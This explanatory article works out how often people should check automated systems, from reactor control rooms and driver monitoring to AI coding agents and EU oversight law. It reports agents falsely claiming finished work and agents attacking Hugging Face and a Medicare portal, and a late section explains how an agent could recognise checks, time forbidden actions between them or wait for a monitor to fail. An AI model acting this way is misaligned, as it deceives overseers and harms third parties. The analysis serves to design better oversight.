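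The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows how important the list is. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor lost cooling water. Nothing in the control room showed that the valve had stuck or how much coolant was in the reactor. The operators believed the valve had closed and there was too much water, and they overrode an emergency pump. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, they discounted readings from other gauges that did not fit this belief. As with the spacecraft aid's wrong diagnoses, more frequent checks would probably not have helped.

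Lapses of attention usually have milder results. *Biosignal-Based Attention Monitoring to Support Nuclear Operator Safety-Relevant Tasks* cites Korean records in which human error caused about 20 per cent of unplanned reactor shutdowns between 2000 and 2011. Insufficient attention was the largest cause of those errors, at just over 26 per cent. If the two shares can be multiplied, inattention caused about one unplanned shutdown in 20. But investigators may disagree about what counts as inattention, for the same reasons that psychologists disagree about complacency.

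Engineers can also build some of the operators' improvements into the alarm system. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes alarms whose limits change with the plant's operating mode, so operators don't have to move set points by hand. A short delay can silence alarms that go on and off because of normal fluctuations. In one analysis of a three-day flood of alarms, two main alarms would have been enough. Removing alarms can also remove warnings, so engineers have to show that the remaining alarms still reveal every fault that matters.

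### When the car checks the driver

A driver using assisted steering and speed control does much the same job as the pilot, but often has far less time to correct an error. UN Regulation 171 covers these systems, which leave the driver responsible for the car. It requires them to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and to escalate their warnings if not. A car that tracks the driver's eyes sets an upper limit on T, the time between checks, but the driver can check more often.

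Such a limit works like the deadline for the climbing aircraft. Suppose a car is following another at 108 km/h with a two-second gap. The car in front brakes hard, the assistance system does not react, and the driver needs one second to respond after seeing the brake lights. If both cars brake equally hard, the driver has to look up within one second of the start of the braking to avoid a collision. If the braking is equally likely to start at any moment while the driver is looking away, the chance of looking up in time is 25 per cent for a four-second look away and 50 per cent for a two-second one.

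To be certain of avoiding this crash, the driver could never look away for more than a second. Anyone who sets a longer limit is relying on the automation, or a separate emergency brake, to handle most sudden events. A longer limit can still protect against slower problems, such as the car drifting out of its lane.

Limiting the length of each look away from the road does not limit the total time a driver spends looking away. If a car gave a warning after five seconds of looking away, a driver could look at a phone for four and a half seconds, glance up for half a second and repeat this for an hour, spending 90 per cent of the time looking at the phone without getting a warning. A designer can prevent this by also limiting the total time spent looking away over, say, the last half minute, or by resetting the timer only after the driver has watched the road for long enough to understand the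 traffic.

After a warning, a driver may look back at the road without understanding what is happening there, and a camera can't easily detect this. The cockpit research gives good reason to worry about it, since experienced pilots sometimes looked at a new mode and didn't grasp what it meant. To test whether warnings restore useful attention, an experimenter would have to present a hazard shortly after a warning and compare the responses with those of drivers who had been watching the road all along. Measuring only how quickly drivers look up would make the warnings seem more effective than they are if some of them are still thinking about their phones.

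### Cheaper looks and longer-lasting ones

A better display can reduce the cost of each look. In the earlier example of steady drift, a display that cut the cost of a look from $8 to $2 would halve both the total cost and the best interval between looks. The supervisor should then look twice as often, so a designer shouldn't judge the display by whether people look at it less.

A display that predicts what will happen next can reduce how often an operator needs to look, because each look stays useful for longer. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, an automatic controller at a refinery keeps 20 to 30 quantities within limits by adjusting six to eight others. One screen showed a temperature of 579.3, with an upper limit of 600. With only these numbers, an operator would have to look again to see whether the temperature was rising towards the limit. The screen also showed the controller's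 prediction of where the temperature would settle, 581.36, so the operator could leave it alone with more confidence.

In the earlier example of the smooth signal, where each check costs $20, a display that supplied the ideal forecast would let someone who predicts in straight lines make about a third fewer checks and cut the cost by 22 per cent. But the display may get its forecast from the same model that the controller uses. If that model is wrong, the process can go wrong while the forecast still looks fine, so the operator needs some measurements that don't depend on the model.

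The refinery's operators also had to navigate separate pages of numbers for each quantity. A redesigned display put the quantities together on an overview, with graphs of their trends and symbols showing how close each was to its limits. Operators could then find the quantity that needed attention without opening every page.

Another approach is to let the supervisor feel what the automation is doing. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) tested this with ten participants and a human operator standing in for the automation. The operator used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target. Each participant saw the cursor and three moving targets, and pressed a key to show which one the operator was following. In one condition, a bar linked the operator's joystick to one under the participant's hand, so the participant could feel every command. In another, participants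 could see the linked joystick move but did not touch it. In the third, they had only the screen.

The joystick controlled the cursor's speed, so a command came before its full effect on the cursor's position. In a simulation, Gilbert and colleagues found that using the command as well as the cursor's position reduced the error in estimating where the target was by about 30 per cent. The results with people were much less clear:

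| What the participant had | Time with the correct target selected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and touch | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |
| Screen and sight of the joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Screen only | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |

Only the difference in accuracy between touching the joystick and seeing it was statistically significant, so the experiment did not establish that feeling the commands is better than having no access to them. The operator happened to follow the targets less accurately in the touch condition than in the screen-only one, which made the participants' task harder and may have hidden some of the benefit of touch. Participants had practised with touch and with the screen alone, but not with the visible joystick, which may partly explain why they did poorly with it. Some also said that the visible joystick distracted them.

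The participants had nothing else to watch, so the experiment could not show whether touch makes checking less demanding. The main appeal of touch for a busy supervisor is that it leaves the eyes free, and testing that would require giving participants a second display to watch at the same time.

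## How often should a person check an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program, usually based on a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task by itself. A coding agent, for example, can spend an hour reading a company's files, writing and running new software, and fixing what goes wrong before anyone looks. Many of an agent's mistakes raise no alarm, so the hidden-failure formula can give a first estimate of how often to check it.

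### What the quantities mean for an agent

A check is a review of what the agent has done, and it mainly takes the reviewer's time. The failure rate, r, is the number of serious errors per hour of the agent's work. The hourly loss, L, comes largely from having to redo later steps that build on an error.

Suppose a review takes 12 minutes of a developer's time, worth $20, and finds every error. If the agent makes a serious error once in ten hours, and each hour of work built on it costs $100 to fix, the best interval between reviews is √(2 × 20 / (0.1 × 100)), or 2 hours. The total cost of reviews and fixes is then $20 an hour.

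The damage may also speed up. A wrong assumption about a database affects one file at first, then every file that uses that one. If the hourly loss starts at zero and rises by g for each hour the error goes unnoticed, an error found after u hours has cost gu²/2, which gives:

Total cost per hour = c/T + rgT²/6

T* = ∛(3c / (rg))

If g is $100, an error costs $50 when the reviewer finds it after one hour, $200 after two and $800 after four. The best interval is about 1.8 hours, only slightly shorter than before. But a late check now adds more to the total cost, as it did with the smoothly varying input.

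A review of four hours' work also takes longer than a review of one. Suppose the reviewer spends 4 of the 12 minutes working out what the agent was trying to do, and reading takes another 4 minutes for each hour of the agent's work. Someone who intends to read everything will spend the same reading time per hour of work whatever the interval, so reading time doesn't affect which interval is best. Only the first 4 minutes count as c, and with a constant hourly loss the best interval falls to about 70 minutes.

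A company can easily measure the reviewer's time, but it can't observe r directly, because its records include only the errors that somebody found. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest planting known errors in otherwise verified work and counting how many reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of the planted errors and find 6 real ones in 100 hours of work, the agent probably made about 20. This works only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and it doesn't measure kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

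The loss is even harder to estimate, because a team can record the hours it spends on rework but cannot easily measure the harm to a customer whose data leaked. The team also needs a log to find out when each error began. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20 per cent reported logging or auditing the agents' actions. The agents' own reports are a poor substitute for a log, since 41 per cent of the developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

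### A faster agent

If an agent works s times as fast and makes as many errors per step as before, it makes s times as many errors per hour. It also builds s times as much on each error in an hour, so L rises s-fold too. The best interval becomes:

T* = √(2c / (sr × sL)) = (1/s) × √(2c / (rL))

The reviewer must therefore check once per fixed amount of work, however quickly the agent gets through it. With 12-minute reviews and the constant hourly loss from the example:

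| Speed of the agent | Best interval | Share of one reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 hours | 10% |
| 5 times | 24 minutes | 50% |
| 10 times | 12 minutes | 100% |
| 20 times | 6 minutes | 200% |

The cost of errors and reviews per unit of work stays the same, so a company could in principle hire a second reviewer for the agent that is 20 times as fast. If it keeps only one reviewer, errors run for longer before they are caught. At 100 times the original speed, a single reviewer who does nothing else can check only every 12 minutes, instead of the optimal 72 seconds, and the cost per unit of work is about five times the minimum.

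The agent could also wait during each review. An agent that is ten times as fast would then work for 12 minutes and wait for 12, which halves its speed advantage. Better accuracy can make up for the added speed, but the agent would have to make a hundredth as many errors per step for the two-hour interval to remain the best one.

Some losses don't grow faster when the agent works faster. If the agent posts a password in public, its speed doesn't affect how quickly thieves exploit the password. In that case only r rises, and the best interval at ten times the speed is 38 minutes rather than 12.

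People are leaving agents alone for longer. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the longest nonstop runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubted that better models were the only cause.

### Looking more closely after an error

The formula assumes that an error is equally likely at any moment. But an agent reads its own earlier output, so a false statement in one step can mislead it in the next. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, looked for this pattern in logs of coding agents. In one session, the agent tried to read a script from the wrong location. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the code for that step.

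Yan and colleagues used a Hawkes model, in which each error temporarily raises the expected rate of further errors. In its simplest form:

Error rate now = baseline + the sum over past errors of a × exp(−u/s)

Here u is the time since a past error, a is the amount an error adds to the rate, and s now measures how long the effect lasts. Their version combined four values of s, from 0.8 to 3.2 minutes, and distinguished wrong actions from wrong statements about the project. They compared it with a baseline that used the same facts about each session but ignored earlier errors.

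They tested both models on 78 sessions not used for fitting. These contained 52 errors. Eight sessions had 31 of the errors, and 49 had none. The model with a memory predicted the timing of the errors better. Spread over the 52 errors, its advantage is equivalent to giving each one about 21 per cent more probability at the moment it happened. Yan and colleagues found a similar but smaller advantage, about 15 per cent per failure, in 950 runs of a benchmark where 12 AI models carried out tasks with conflicting goals.

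This evidence is only suggestive. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and an earlier test on 20 errors left it unclear whether the memory improved the timing. The model also did slightly worse than the baseline on one of the five software projects. Errors may also cluster because some tasks are hard, rather than because one error causes another. Either way, a recent error is a reason to check again soon, but correcting it prevents later errors only if it would have caused them.

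If an error raised r from 0.1 an hour to 0.9, the best interval in the example would shorten from 2 hours to 40 minutes. But with effects as brief as the ones in the fitted model, even the longest-lasting part would have shrunk to 4 per cent of its initial size after ten minutes. The reviewer would do better to stay and watch for a few minutes than to return in 40. (Yan and colleagues chose these durations in advance, so the danger may really last longer.)

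They then simulated a project in which a controller decides when a person should take over from the agent, how carefully that person should check, and when to hand the work back. The simulation gives human control a higher penalty than agent control, adds a penalty for every handover, and assumes that checking makes one error less likely to lead to another. A learning algorithm found a policy by trial and error. In the run they illustrate, the policy moved towards a human takeover after errors, then towards lighter checking and handing back control as time passed without errors. It scored better than keeping either the agent or the person in charge throughout.

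The amount of human attention the policy used depended heavily on the simulation's assumptions. In runs that began with the agent in charge, the person had control 46 per cent of the time. That fell to 1 per cent when each error had half as much effect on later ones, and to 14 per cent when the fixed cost of human control was a quarter higher. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real project, so the simulation supports closer checking after an error, but a supervisor can't use it to work out how much closer.

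It also assumes that the supervisor sees every error promptly. The errors in the real logs were labelled in hindsight, sometimes using evidence that appeared only later in the session. A supervisor who hears of an error half an hour late may take over after the risky period has passed. Yan and colleagues suggest that such delays could make sustained supervision more valuable than reacting to incidents.

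### Approving without reading

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. The check has to come before the action if the harm can't be undone, but it only helps if the person reads the request.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reader would approve the same share if only 3 per cent of requests were bad. To test this, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The share who refused was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

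The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so developers at work may do better. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check.

In the earlier example of irreversible payments, a person who stopped 80 per cent of the bad ones saved an average of $4 per approval. Someone who stops 13.6 per cent saves 68 cents, and someone who stops 5 per cent saves 25 cents. At $100 an hour, 25 cents pays for nine seconds of attention. Adding approval requests can therefore make each one less useful, even though it looks like more oversight.

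Developers report similar habits. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent even among those who carefully read most or all of the finished code, which may show no trace of an action such as reading a password file. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70 per cent against 43), though Wu and colleagues could not rule out that another difference between the groups explained this. The answers are self-reports from the 203 of 583 submissions that passed screening.

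In the sampling models, the right amount of checking depends on the task, through r and L. But in the survey, differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2 per cent. Some developers may have given more freedom because their projects were safer, but that explanation fits badly with the finding that people working on safety-critical systems reported more unread approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

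Some requests are also hard to judge even when a person reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from older research on security warnings that showing people a request doesn't ensure that they understand it.

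Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's usage data, that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. This shift could be a sensible use of attention, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how often people check, because someone who checks and finds nothing wrong has no reason to interrupt.

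### Monitors that call a person

Anthropic's AI classifier replaces most permission requests by examining each action and blocking those it classifies as dangerous. After a block, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking permission for its actions.

The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed the testers. A monitor that caught 89 per cent of the errors in the two-hour example would let the reviewer check every 6 hours instead, provided the reviewer can find what the monitor missed.

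In the experiment, the testers rarely stopped commands that the classifier had missed. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers stopped 6 of those, or 5 per cent. If their successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A person who glances at the same line of text as the monitor therefore adds very little. A reviewer with different evidence, such as a list of the files that changed, might add more. Wu and colleagues found some support for this, since developers who inspected such lists were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without reading them.

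Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment, which matter because a monitor that blocked everything would also have caught every dangerous command. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, saw at least one block in about 10 per cent of sessions. This suggests that the monitor doesn't interrupt constantly, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose the classifier may work on different tasks.

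Users also want to decide in advance when an agent should call them. In the survey, 65 per cent wanted it to stop before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent when instructions were ambiguous. A company can enforce a stop before changes to particular files, but an agent that has misunderstood an instruction may carry on without detecting the ambiguity. Similarly, rules that the user sets beforehand may not fit a later situation that the user didn't have in mind. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a study that examined 21 proposed designs and 5 commercial agents and raised this problem. The study also found that current systems often leave people to choose between repeated requests and an automated review they can't inspect.

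### Keeping reviewers able to check

A good automated checker can leave people less able to work without it. Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, define verification capacity as the ability to detect a particular kind of error when the checker is unavailable. In their model, an organisation pays for practice and training to maintain this ability. The better the checker, the less a skilled person adds while it is available, so the organisation spends less on practice and training.

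| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results are simulated, and most of the gap closes once the organisation starts retraining. The organisation in the model has lower expected costs with the best checker, even though it bears the full harm of its errors and foresees the loss of skill.

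Reviewers who have lost skill also need to check more often. Under the formula for imperfect checks, the two-hour interval in the example becomes 93 minutes for reviewers who catch 75 per cent of errors and 42 minutes for those who catch 21.5 per cent. Even these intervals are too long, because someone who no longer recognises a type of error will probably miss it again at the next check.

The best real-world evidence comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that after hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 per cent before. Gan and Gan caution that the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

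An organisation has to start retraining people before the checker fails. If reviewers lose 10 per cent of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they need to start with 37 per cent more capability than required (1/0.9³ = 1.37). Nuclear regulators already require regular practice. A US reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. In the model, requiring reviewers to always be able to catch half of the errors unaided would raise costs by about 15 per cent for the organisation with the best checker.

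To find out whether reviewers meet such a rule, the organisation has to count false alarms too, since a reviewer who rejects everything misses nothing. Gan and Gan use a standard index of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good work rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and rejects 5 per cent of the good work has a d′ of 1.645. A test with 100 errors and 100 good cases estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. At the same false-alarm rate, the true share of errors caught could be from about 31 to 69 per cent, so a single test of this size would detect only a large loss of skill.

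### Two intrusions discovered late

In 2026, OpenAI, another AI developer, discovered two intrusions well after they happened. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI attributed it to its own agents on 20 July. In August, OpenAI learned of an intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal that had taken place on 18 June, six to eleven weeks earlier.

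More frequent checks could have changed the Hugging Face attack only if they had come before it ended. A weekly review at a fixed time would have had about a 43 per cent chance of falling within a three-day attack, while a daily review would certainly have fallen within it. Either review would have detected the attack only if the reviewer looked at the right agents and recognised what they were doing. The dates don't show whether nobody looked or somebody looked and missed it, and a shorter interval would clearly have helped only if nobody looked.

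After 13 July, a check could no longer have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it could have let OpenAI contain its agents and warn Hugging Face sooner. The attack began 23 days after the Medicare portal intrusion, so a review that recognised the intrusion within three weeks would have given OpenAI a reason to tighten its precautions before the attack. It is impossible to know whether tighter precautions would have stopped it. The hidden-failure formula leaves out this possible benefit because it treats r as known and counts only the harm that a check cuts short.

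### When the agent can tell that someone is watching

All of these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking it. But a system that can recognise a check may behave well only during it. This doesn't require much intelligence. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI agent might learn to do something similar if its training rewarded it for passing reviews and it could tell reviews from ordinary work.

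If an AI agent could recognise when it was being checked, its record of past checks would be misleading. A long run of clean checks puts a rough upper limit on an ordinary machine's failure rate, but for such an agent it shows only how the agent behaves when it thinks someone is watching. The agent could behave much worse the rest of the time.

A regular schedule also lets an agent time its actions to avoid the checks. Suppose a reviewer checks every hour, and some forbidden activity takes ten minutes and leaves no trace. If the activity starts at a random time, the reviewer has a 17 per cent chance of seeing it, but an agent that starts just after a check is never caught. If the checks come at random times instead, averaging one an hour, the chance is 15 per cent whenever the agent starts. Random checks are therefore only slightly less likely to catch an ordinary fault, and the agent gains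 nothing by waiting.

Random timing helps less with harm that continues until somebody finds it. An agent that starts causing harm just after a check has, on average, a full interval before the next one, whether the checks are regular or random. The expected loss from each failure is then LT rather than LT/2, and the best interval in the example shortens from 2 hours to about 1 hour 25 minutes.

The agent could also wait until the checker breaks down. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the most informative checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors on average, but 78.5 per cent just after the checker fails following a long reliable period. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an agent that can choose that moment.

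Checks may also improve the agent's behaviour. If the agent behaves well whenever a check is possible, and can't tell when one is coming, then checks lower r as well as shortening the time that errors last, so more checking is worth more than the formula suggests. Reading logs afterwards is an easy way to achieve this, because the agent can't know while it works which parts somebody will read. But the logs have to record everything that matters, and the agent must not be able to alter them.

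### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include systems that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions.

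Neither article sets an interval between checks. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which allows but doesn't require a calculation like the ones above. A developer could put a checking interval in the instructions. Gan and Gan note that the Act also doesn't specify how reviewers should stay competent when AI does the routine work.

Checking at fixed intervals would not by itself make oversight effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that the overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. Regular checks provide some of that knowledge, but they don't help a reviewer who can't stop the system, or one whose work is so dull that, according to Sterz and colleagues,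 a normal person can't help letting their mind wander.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. A coding agent that writes ordinary business software would usually be in neither group.
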